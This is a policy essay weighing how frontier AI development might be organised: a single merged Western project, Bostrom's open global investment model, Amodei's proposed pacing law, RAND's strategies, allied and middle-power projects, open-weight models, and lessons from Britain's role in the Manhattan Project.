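Even so, people who are very worried about losing control of AI don't all want a single project. Larsen, Dean and colleagues had earlier predicted that the race between companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, yet their plan, *AI 2040*, has dozens of companies catching up with the leaders. Hausenloy and colleagues were also worried and wanted one laboratory for the whole world. Both plans limit how fast anyone may develop AI. A Western merger would not impose such a limit by itself, and if the merged project kept racing China as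 fast as it could, the danger might not fall at all.

### If management matters more

The number of projects may matter less than how well people run them. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or a well-designed, accountable institution. Several companies could work under rules that prevent disasters, or under rules that waste their safety researchers' time. Hadshar and Davidson expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to be larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

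They also point out that the American government would have to do a good job whether it managed one project or regulated several. It is therefore hard to avoid the problems of an incompetent government by changing the number of projects. Washington's inconsistent treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a bad sign for both arrangements.

The number of projects still matters if management is mediocre, because it affects the risks of abuse of power and loss of control differently. If one company helps officials abuse their power, an independent company with a similar model can expose them or help their opponents, so several projects are safer as long as at least one behaves well. But one careless developer could be enough to cause a loss of control, and each additional developer increases that risk. Someone who expects poor management should therefore want several projects if abuse of power is the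 greater worry, and one or very few if loss of control is.

### One shared base model, many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a single project does only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the long first stage of a training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to follow instructions or do particular jobs. The project would have to give many private companies access to models close to its best, and those companies would fine-tune the models and sell them.

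This would keep the most expensive stage in one place and still give the public a choice of suppliers. Companies would compete on price and usefulness, but none of them could start a race to pre-train the largest model.

The stages overlap because fine-tuning can add abilities as well as improve behavior. A model that was safe when it left the project might therefore be less safe after a company trained it further. The project would have to test the finished products too, or limit how much training companies could add. It would also have to decide where to keep the weights. If it sent them to every company, it would lose much of the security benefit of a merger. If companies fine-tuned the models on the project's machines, the weights would stay in one place, but the project could cut off any company's access.

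Hadshar and Davidson's own doubt about safeguards also applies here. The project would share models close to its best one but keep the best for itself. A later government could also drop the rule requiring it to share, though the companies would be rich and numerous enough to object.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's "open global investment" model leaves development to companies and gives other countries a part in it through the stock market. Bostrom thinks the industry already roughly resembles this model and that governments should move closer to it, or at least avoid nationalisation. He sets out a version with a single American company, which he calls "AGI Corp". It would work as follows:

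1. The company sells shares to the public, and individuals, pension funds and state investment funds around the world buy them.
2. It issues several classes of shares with the same right to profits but different numbers of votes. In his illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone may buy class A. Classes B and C could be limited to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI, and founders and other important parties might receive class C.
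3. Foreign governments may invest too, including rivals such as China, perhaps up to 20 percent per country.
4. The host government helps the company get ahead with subsidies, tax breaks and limits on its competitors' access to chips. The company buys up competitors, and the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it.
5. The company strengthens its board and internal oversight, and charities that aim to benefit all of humanity hold some of the shares.
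6. The host government keeps its power to make laws. It can block a dangerous product, stop the development of more advanced models until they meet safety standards, and require background checks on staff.
7. The host government also promises not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. The company spreads some of its data centres across other countries so that its host cannot easily seize everything.

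A version with several companies would leave out the fourth step. Bostrom takes no position on which version is better, so his model is more an alternative to state ownership than an answer to how many projects there should be. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to the first step.

#### Who would benefit

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

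The comparison is fair, but it only favors the stock market over a project limited to one country. The citizens of the G7 countries are about a tenth of the world's population. By the same method, a project that they all owned equally would score about 0.90, which is as good as the stock market. Profits are also easier to spread than control. If class C shares made up 1 percent of the total and all the others were class A, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, but founders and governments would have strong reasons to keep the class C shares.

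#### Whether the promise would hold

The seventh step is the weakest because investors would have to believe that the American government would leave an enormously valuable company alone. Bostrom expects such a company to be a tempting target, especially if people blame it for job losses, and hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders would defend it. Since he wrote, Senator Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies through a tax, which is what the promise is meant to rule out. Even if his bill never passes, foreign investors will have noticed it.

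Bostrom also considers a technical guarantee. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. Two-thirds of the countries together could stop the data centres, but no single country could. Washington seems unlikely to accept this, because the Pentagon would not accept even an American company's limits on a model, and this scheme would let foreign governments shut down the data centres.

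Bostrom concedes that AI may advance faster than officials can write regulations. In that case he would have the company meet regularly with a government task force, host government representatives in its offices or enter a formal partnership. Each of those steps would make the company more like the state project it is supposed to replace. The company's main advantages are practical, since private investors would pay for most of it, it could begin under existing company law, and current AI companies would probably prefer it to nationalisation.

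### Private labs under strong law

Amodei's proposal would keep the companies separate and give the government power to stop them. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The fuller outline he published on November 30 would also cover what companies do before release.

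The outline has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and further training inside the company.
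- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Once models reached certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a stronger one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen. During that time, it can use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Parekh reports Amodei's remark that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, whereas a law would delay its American competitors too and leave their order roughly the same. That is a good reason to prefer a law to a promise,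 and it applies to the rest of Anthropic's voluntary steps, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

China would not have to wait, and Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The United States would lose less than 60 to 90 days per model, though, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

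If Congress passed all five parts, the government would get much of the safety benefit of a single project without a merger. Officials could stop a dangerous training run, and the companies could still sue them. The government would not get the weights or the pooled compute, and it would still have to protect several sets of weights. A later Congress could repeal the law. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so stricter state laws could survive a repeal.

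Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He was responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. This objection is stronger against voluntary promises than against a law that lets officials block Anthropic's own models. It still matters who writes the details of such a law, because a leading company would gain from thresholds that suited it.

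Getting the law passed may be the hardest part. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the more specific November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### RAND's advice to keep options open

In 2026, RAND advised the United States not to commit to one approach yet. Under its "Freedom of Action" strategy, the government would spend money now so that it could choose later, when it knew more about where AI was heading (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*).

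RAND describes seven strategies that the United States might eventually need. Two would suit a centralised project. In "dominance", the United States leads AI development and suppresses it elsewhere. In "co-development", it leads a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute and shared governance. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and incident reports, and "acceleration" leaves safety to markets and competition. The other three are a verified worldwide halt, an American halt backed by force against foreign programmes, and protected settlements where some people could survive if everything else fails.

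The right choice depends on five things that nobody knows yet: how soon AI will become too dangerous to justify its benefits, whether people can live stably alongside it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can stop an AI programme. If a decisive lead is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone may make sense. If AI is likely to spread anyway, a national project would give up the benefits of competition for a lead that would not last. If the danger is near, strategies that delay it look better.

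Two other RAND papers give reasons not to rely entirely on winning a race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that countries will race because each expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the United States more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) call for a global security system that keeps competing countries stable enough to prepare for advanced AI.

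Keeping options open still means spending money. RAND wants the government to learn to monitor compute at home and abroad, develop technology for checking compliance with international agreements, train regulators and write emergency plans. Officials would need most of these for Amodei's law as well as for a single project. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy instead, and compares this to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

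RAND's advice supports leaving the companies separate for now, because a government could merge them later but would struggle to divide a single project's staff, model weights and chips into real competitors again. Waiting is also risky, because a merger arranged during an emergency would leave little time to design safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if centralisation is going to happen anyway, it is better to start working towards a good version early. The government could draft the rules for a single project now without merging the companies.

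## What foreign partners would contribute and what they could withhold

The United States would depend on other countries whether it had one AI project or several, because no country can make a frontier AI chip alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argues for bringing those countries into a public-private partnership. Allies could supply chips, talent and energy and pay part of the cost. They could also threaten to withhold these contributions.

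### Chips and chipmaking machines

The allies' most valuable asset is their role in making chips. American companies dominate both ends of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy them in huge numbers and rent out access to them. Companies in allied countries do most of the work in between. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture Nvidia's designs. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive coating used in the printing.

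Few companies can replace any of these suppliers. Belfield compares the chip industry with nuclear technology, where each item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. When he wrote, the United States was paying TSMC large subsidies to build factories there, but the company planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. New American factories would weaken Taiwan's position over time, though they would still need Dutch machines.

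A refusal to supply would slow an American project rather than shut it down. If TSMC stopped shipping, the chips already installed at New Carlisle would keep running, and the shortage would affect only new data centres. If ASML stopped, existing chip factories could keep producing for some time but would struggle to expand. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a project that could not get new chips would soon fall behind one that could.

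The United States could retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, which has helped Washington keep the most advanced machines out of China, and TSMC's factories use American equipment and design software. A serious dispute could therefore cut both sides off from supplies they need.

### Talent, energy and money

Belfield looks mainly to Britain and Canada for talent, which also have a long record of sharing intelligence with the United States. But governments have much less control over people than over machines. Britain can't stop a researcher from taking a job in California as easily as the Netherlands can refuse ASML an export licence.

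But Washington could lose foreign researchers through its own rules. Belfield notes that many government facilities employ only citizens, and sometimes only people born in the country. A national project with such rules would turn away many people who now work for American AI companies. An allied project would have a reason to accept them, and their home governments could help vet them.

Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity for industry. An American project probably couldn't use most of it, because Belfield wants the data centres in the United States, where American agencies can guard them. Canada can send power across the border, but France can't. Spreading a training run across several countries would use more of the allies' power but make the run slower and harder to secure. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to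 train this way. European electricity would be more useful for running finished models close to their users.

The financial argument for including foreign partners has weakened the most over time. Belfield expected a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and its data centre to cost about ten times as much. He thought spending hundreds of billions on one cluster and training run would be among the largest corporate investments ever. If several governments borrowed the money, they would share the debt, and lenders might charge less interest because the risk would be spread.

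American companies now spend that much in a year. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists the 2026 capital spending plans of the four largest: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or about $740 billion in total. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the AI share pays for serving customers rather than training. Even so, a project that kept these companies as partners, as Belfield wants, would need little allied money. By comparison, Japan is investing $500 million in the Genesis Mission over five years. Allied money would matter more if the US government took the companies over and had to pay their bills.

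### Whether allies would use their leverage

Belfield thinks allies would much rather join an American project than compete with it. If Washington shut them out, though, they could threaten to build their own, with Dutch machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian power. That threat gives Washington a reason to let them in, because even if their project never caught up, it would leave fewer chips for the American project, which would lose ground to China.

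He doubts the threat is fully credible. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China. If Washington threatened to withdraw that protection, they would have to provide for their own defence or persuade Britain or France to protect them, and he considers both unlikely. He concludes that the possibility of a rival project gives allies some leverage, but not much.

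Taiwan could hurt an American project sooner than any other ally, by halting TSMC's shipments, but it also has the most to lose if the United States abandons it. The Netherlands is in less immediate danger, but a ban on ASML's exports would take longer to have an effect. The allies would also have to act together, but Washington could offer any one of them a separate deal. That deal might resemble Japan's agreement on the Genesis Mission, which gave Japan places in eleven research teams but no vote.

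A smaller threat is easier to believe. An ally could ask for guaranteed access to the project's models in return for a guaranteed supply of chips or machines. It should ask before joining, because it can't take back money it has already paid or chips already in American data centres. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions in an allied project and to consult its partners, who could object or leave. Leaving would worry the US government only if the project still needed something from that partner. A country that ships new chips every month would therefore keep more influence than one that made a single payment at the start.

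### Belfield's ranking of three kinds of project

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties, where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (it tests AI thoroughly before using it) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (it avoids a harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
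| Peaceful (it is unlikely to provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who control it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks companies last on safety because they compete for customers and wouldn't bear all the harm from an accident. He ranks a national project last on misuse because it would put so much power in one government's hands. He ranks an allied project first on both, since a dangerous decision would need several governments' agreement. He also ranks it first on avoiding a race and conflict, partly because he thinks it could reassure rival states more easily.

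The ranks add up to 16 for a private project, 16 for a national one and 10 for an allied one. Belfield doesn't add them up, and the totals are weak evidence. Ranks show the order of the projects but not how far apart they are. An allied project might be slightly safer than a national one and much less secure, yet each difference would count as one point. Adding the ranks also gives every property the same weight, although some overlap. For example, a project that avoids a race is also less likely to provoke a conflict. Counting those two properties as one would change the totals to 14, 13 and 9, breaking the tie between private and national projects.

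The allied project would keep its lead unless the weights changed a lot. The private project would draw level only if feasibility counted four times as much as each of the other properties, and the national project only if it counted seven times as much. But an allied project that nobody can set up will not be safe, secure or peaceful, whatever its scores. Feasibility is therefore better treated as a condition a project must meet than as one of seven properties to weigh.

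If the allied project fails that condition, neither of the other two is a clear winner in the ranking. The national project is better on legitimacy, security and safety, and the private one is better on avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and resisting misuse. If the allied project passes, it is first on five of the remaining six properties and second on security. The choice then depends almost entirely on how likely governments are to set one up. The ranking doesn't show this, because third place could mean a 40 percent chance or a 1 percent chance.

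Belfield suggests testing the partnership with a pilot. Since customers will already have ordered the current generation of chips, the governments would promise to buy the next one. They would use those chips to build one frontier cluster and train one model under strict security. If that went well, they would buy the following generation too, and eventually bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. The pilot would be a reasonable test of whether the members could work together, but not of whether the companies would give up their own projects. Belfield leaves that step until later, and it might be the hardest.

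### A project without the United States

Middle powers could also pool their resources without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explain how in their November 2025 blueprint. They argue that these countries otherwise face two bad choices. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, restrict their access or keep the best models for itself. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces fall behind.

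The economic argument for pooling is that training costs the same however many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the plan on the OECD's AI website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of writing the book, and each can then print as many copies as it needs. The blueprint projects these costs in billions of dollars:

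| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Hardware for one leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Ten countries that split the cost of the 2028 training run equally would pay $660 million each, which any G7 government could afford. But the estimates cover one run and one cluster, not a laboratory's whole annual budget. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method behind the figures is unreliable, and they list much higher forecasts, such as Amodei's, which expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

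The partnership would also start a long way behind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. In their count of known clusters, the United States led the rest of the G7 by nearly 14 to 1. The $740 billion that the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 would buy about 36 clusters at the blueprint's 2028 price. Middle powers could probably afford one leading cluster, but they would find it much harder to keep building new ones at the American pace.

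Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which built good models for less money, as evidence that clever methods can make up for some of the shortfall. But they describe those models as comparable to the frontier though still below it, so the examples support a plan to stay close behind the leaders more than a plan to lead. Clever designs also give only a short-lived advantage if a company with more chips can copy them.

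A more promising idea is to specialise in reliability. Hospitals, banks and governments need AI they can check and control, and Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers could earn their trust through strong data protection and the rule of law. Such a project would not have to beat the best American model on every test, but it would compete with American companies for the same customers.

#### The 87 researchers

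Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent. They report that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They took the 100 names from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning", a label researchers choose for themselves.

The 87 include anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States or China, so the number is much larger than the pool of people a partnership could count on. A Canadian who has spent 20 years in San Francisco is included, and so is a Chinese researcher in London. The other 13 come from the United States or China and work in one of those two countries. The figure therefore shows that most leading researchers have some tie to a third country, but not how many live in one or would move. Citations also favour people with long careers who publish their work,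 while much of what a frontier laboratory needs is engineering that companies keep secret.

Some of the 87 might still come. Abecassis and colleagues propose offering them high pay, enough compute and work on a project with public aims, and note that many researchers dislike the secrecy of the big companies. Bengio's involvement shows that the idea appeals to at least one prominent scientist. Of the things offered, enough compute would be the hardest to provide.

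#### Europe's gigafactories

Much of that compute was supposed to come from the EU's AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to provide more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. At the start of December 2026, the EU had not chosen anyone to build them.

The EU invited bids on July 30, 2026, for up to seven AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four are to have at least 75,000 processors and three at least 100,000. The original deadline was November 12. In October the European Commission moved it to December 3 after no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November the deadline for the four smaller sites was moved again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU, the body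 that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, explains in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. The three largest sites kept the December deadline.

The winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A site whose contract is signed in spring 2027 might therefore not start operating until autumn 2028. The largest sites may open with only 40,000 processors and expand to 100,000 in a second phase, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe.

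At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 600,000 processors in total. If these were equivalent to H100s, the sites together would have less compute than New Carlisle has now. If they were newer chips, each worth several H100s, the total could be well above New Carlisle's, but it would still be spread over seven places. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia and three other companies that would divide a single gigafactory further, among linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would help share out jobs and electricity, but it would make a large training run harder.

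The money is also less certain than the EU's headline figure of €30 billion suggests, because public bodies are to provide only about €10 billion and private investors the rest (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the public share at $11.4 billion. At the exchange rate this implies, the whole programme would cost about $34 billion, slightly less than New Carlisle alone.

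Only a small part of the public share is firm. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the site's computing equipment, but it will not pay for construction. The builders have to raise the money first and find other customers for the remaining time.

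Those customers could be American, because the rules allow large foreign cloud companies to reserve capacity. The services they run there may also be exempt from the conditions meant to keep a gigafactory under European control. Letting them in makes commercial sense, because a half-empty data centre would lose money. But it is a serious problem for a joint frontier project, which might have to outbid Microsoft or Google for time in a European gigafactory.

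The chips will mostly be American as well. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to American chips. Washington could therefore withhold chips from a middle-power project, much as Belfield imagined allies withholding supplies from an American one. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could threaten to hold back chipmaking machines, manufacturing and memory respectively in return, but Taiwan would again have to worry about its defence.

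### Using open-weight models instead

A country can get a capable model much more cheaply by downloading one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the models.

Several governments have already built on such models. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes a Taiwanese project that spent $7.4 million training Meta's Llama models further on local government and media text. Singapore spent about $52 million on models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. It trained its first versions from scratch, then built on Llama and later on a Google model. Singapore's first version was much worse overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 but better at recognising emotional tone in the region's languages. Taiwan's budget was less than 2 percent of the blueprint's cost estimate for one leading training run in 2025, and Singapore's was about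 11 percent.

These projects met a real need. Chavez reports that a separate Taiwanese model, when asked for the date of National Day, gave October 1, which is China's. Chinese training data probably contributed to the mistake. Further training on local text can correct errors like this without a frontier project.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that open-weight models may be good enough for many businesses. They give two estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones: more than six months in a table of options, and three months for certain abilities elsewhere. They have four objections to relying on them:

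- Licences can limit what a country does with a model. Llama's, for example, rules out most military uses.
- Security agencies may stop companies from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough.
- Training costs so much, and serving each extra customer so little, that a few leading companies may take most of the market and pull further ahead.
- Followers lose the profits that would pay for their next model, and their whole economy works with weaker tools.

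The objection about licences is the easiest to answer, because a country can choose a model with a less restrictive licence. The two economic objections depend on how much a delay of a few months matters. It matters very little for writing letters or summarising documents, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence, or if the leading companies used their newest models to speed up their own research.

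The strongest objection is that open releases may end. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would get no new ones while the leaders kept improving. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so it would mainly be up to Beijing and Chinese companies whether releases continue. American firms have also become dependent on these models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users and warns that removing the models later would take years.

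Middle powers would not have time to start a frontier project after open-weight releases stopped. The gigafactories may take more than two years from the call for bids to the first working site, and building a research team takes time too. Countries need chips both to run open-weight models and to train their own, so buying compute makes sense either way. They could use open models for everyday work and pool a smaller sum for a joint team that trained models from scratch, even if those models were well behind the frontier. That would cost far less than the full blueprint and would give them people who could train a model if they ever had to do it alone.

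## What the Manhattan Project shows about sharing secrets with allies

Belfield expects an ally to keep influence over an American AI project only while the project needs something from it. Britain's part in the Manhattan Project is a good test of that idea. Britain led the research in 1941, lost access to American results in early 1943, regained some of it that August, lost it again in 1946 and recovered it in 1958. What each country could offer the other explains most, but not all, of these changes.

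### From leader to junior partner

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need no more than about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A British committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that such a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and its report helped persuade American officials to take the idea seriously.

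That October, President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or run it jointly. British officials thought they were ahead and responded coolly, but they never had as much to bargain with again. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, was warning Churchill that its pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". The US Army was about to build factories on a scale that Britain could not match.

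James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior government science adviser, wanted to cut the British off at that point. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces his December 1942 letter, which argued that the only reason to share a military secret with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing uranium-235 or plutonium, the two materials that could fuel a bomb, so he reasoned that telling British scientists how to make them would not help.

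Conant also considered how the allies might retaliate. Canada could refuse to supply heavy water, which some reactors use, but he thought the project could manage without it. Losing Canadian uranium ore would be riskier, because the Americans' stock from the Belgian Congo was too small for the whole project. He accepted both risks, partly because secrets would be easier to keep if fewer people knew them.

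In January 1943 American officials told the British that they would share only what Britain could use during the war. Churchill asked his advisers about building a bomb alone, and they told him it would be slow and very expensive. The United States had already contracted for much of Canada's uranium and heavy water. Like the rival project Belfield imagines for allies today, a British bomb was therefore not a believable threat.

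Churchill got Britain back into the project anyway. According to Wellerstein, Conant's colleague Vannevar Bush thought at one point that he had persuaded Roosevelt to exclude the British, but Churchill changed the president's mind by mid-1943. This is the main exception to Belfield's rule. Roosevelt needed Britain for the rest of the war, even though it had little that the bomb project needed. An ally that matters for other reasons may therefore get into an AI project without contributing much to it, though its place will depend on the leaders who agreed to let it in.

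### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec on August 19, 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five parts:

1. The two countries would never use the bomb against each other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to others without the other's consent.
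4. The president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war, because the United States was paying for most of the production.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the joint work.

The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. It was to agree on the programme of work in each country, divide up scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement included no voting rule, and the committee remained subject to the governments. Canada had a seat but did not sign the agreement. Churchill sent its prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy for his "most secret information", according to the Churchill Archives Centre.

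Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could see everything. Others were to share scientific research fully with people working on the same part of the problem, but could exchange information about the design and operation of large plants only under "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee approved.

That second rule gave General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, a way to keep the British out. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, says in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves kept such arrangements ready for his own purposes. The British saw almost nothing of Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium. James Chadwick, who led the British team, visited once. Groves also kept most American information from the Canadians, who were building their own laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River.

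Conant had foreseen the difficulty in his letter, where he called the line between research and development "nebulous" because the same people often did both. The line is at least as hard to draw in AI, where the engineers who carry out a large training run often invent the methods it uses. If an agreement promised allies "research" but not "production", whoever sorted the documents into those categories would decide how much the allies got.

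#### Whether the allies had a say

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield writes that the Manhattan Project gave its allies no part in decisions, and adds in a note that the Americans excluded Britain and Canada and denied them the bomb after the war. This overstates Britain's exclusion from decisions, because the second part of the agreement let Britain veto an attack on Japan. American officials asked for Britain's consent, and Britain gave it at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on July 4, 1945.

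But Britain's consent was close to a formality. Churchill wanted to win the war with Japan, so he had no reason to refuse, and American officials chose the targets and the timing. Belfield is right about Canada, which had no veto, and mostly right about the daily running of the project. Britain did have a veto over the most important decision, whether to use the bomb, but it could only approve or refuse at the end.

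The veto would also be hard to copy for AI. Dropping an atomic bomb is rare and obvious, so both sides knew when they had to ask for consent. People use an AI model millions of times a day. An ally could realistically hold a veto over releasing a model or giving it to the armed forces, but not over each use.

### What the British team added

About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Peierls led a group of theorists there. James Tuck helped develop the explosive lenses, shaped charges that squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. In Wellerstein's view, the British scientists made major contributions to the finished weapon. Conant had underestimated them because he judged Britain by its lack of factories.

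The British also learned much about plutonium from the work at Los Alamos, even though they could not visit the plutonium plant. Nobody could take that knowledge back when they went home.

### Why the promises did not last

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and reached an agreement that, on paper, gave Britain everything it wanted. "Full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

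Roosevelt died the following April, and Churchill lost an election in July. According to an editor's note in the U.S. State Department's published records, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park text at the time. The secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945, President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers again promised "full and effective cooperation." Groves and Anderson drafted a paper to put the promise into practice. According to the U.S. State Department's record of a committee meeting, the paper would have replaced all of the Quebec Agreement, including the part on commercial benefits. The talks failed, and in April 1946 Truman told the British that he had not promised to help them build a plant.

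Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Act put the work under a civilian commission and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials, regardless of who had made the discovery. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act made no exception for Britain, so American officials could no longer share even the weapons work that British scientists had helped to do.

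The wartime promises could not prevent this for three reasons. Most members of Congress did not know about them, because Roosevelt had kept them secret. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if Congress had seen the Quebec Agreement. The promises also had little legal force, because they were agreements between leaders that the Senate had never approved, and American courts follow a newer act of Congress even when it conflicts with a ratified treaty. Finally, Britain had already handed over its research and could not take it back.

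Britain still had its veto and a useful share of the uranium ore that the two countries were buying from the Congo. Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, learned of the veto in 1947 and were furious that a foreign government could stop the United States from using its own bomb. In January 1948, less than five years after gaining the veto, Britain gave it up and let the Americans have the Congo ore for two years in return for information on a limited list of subjects.

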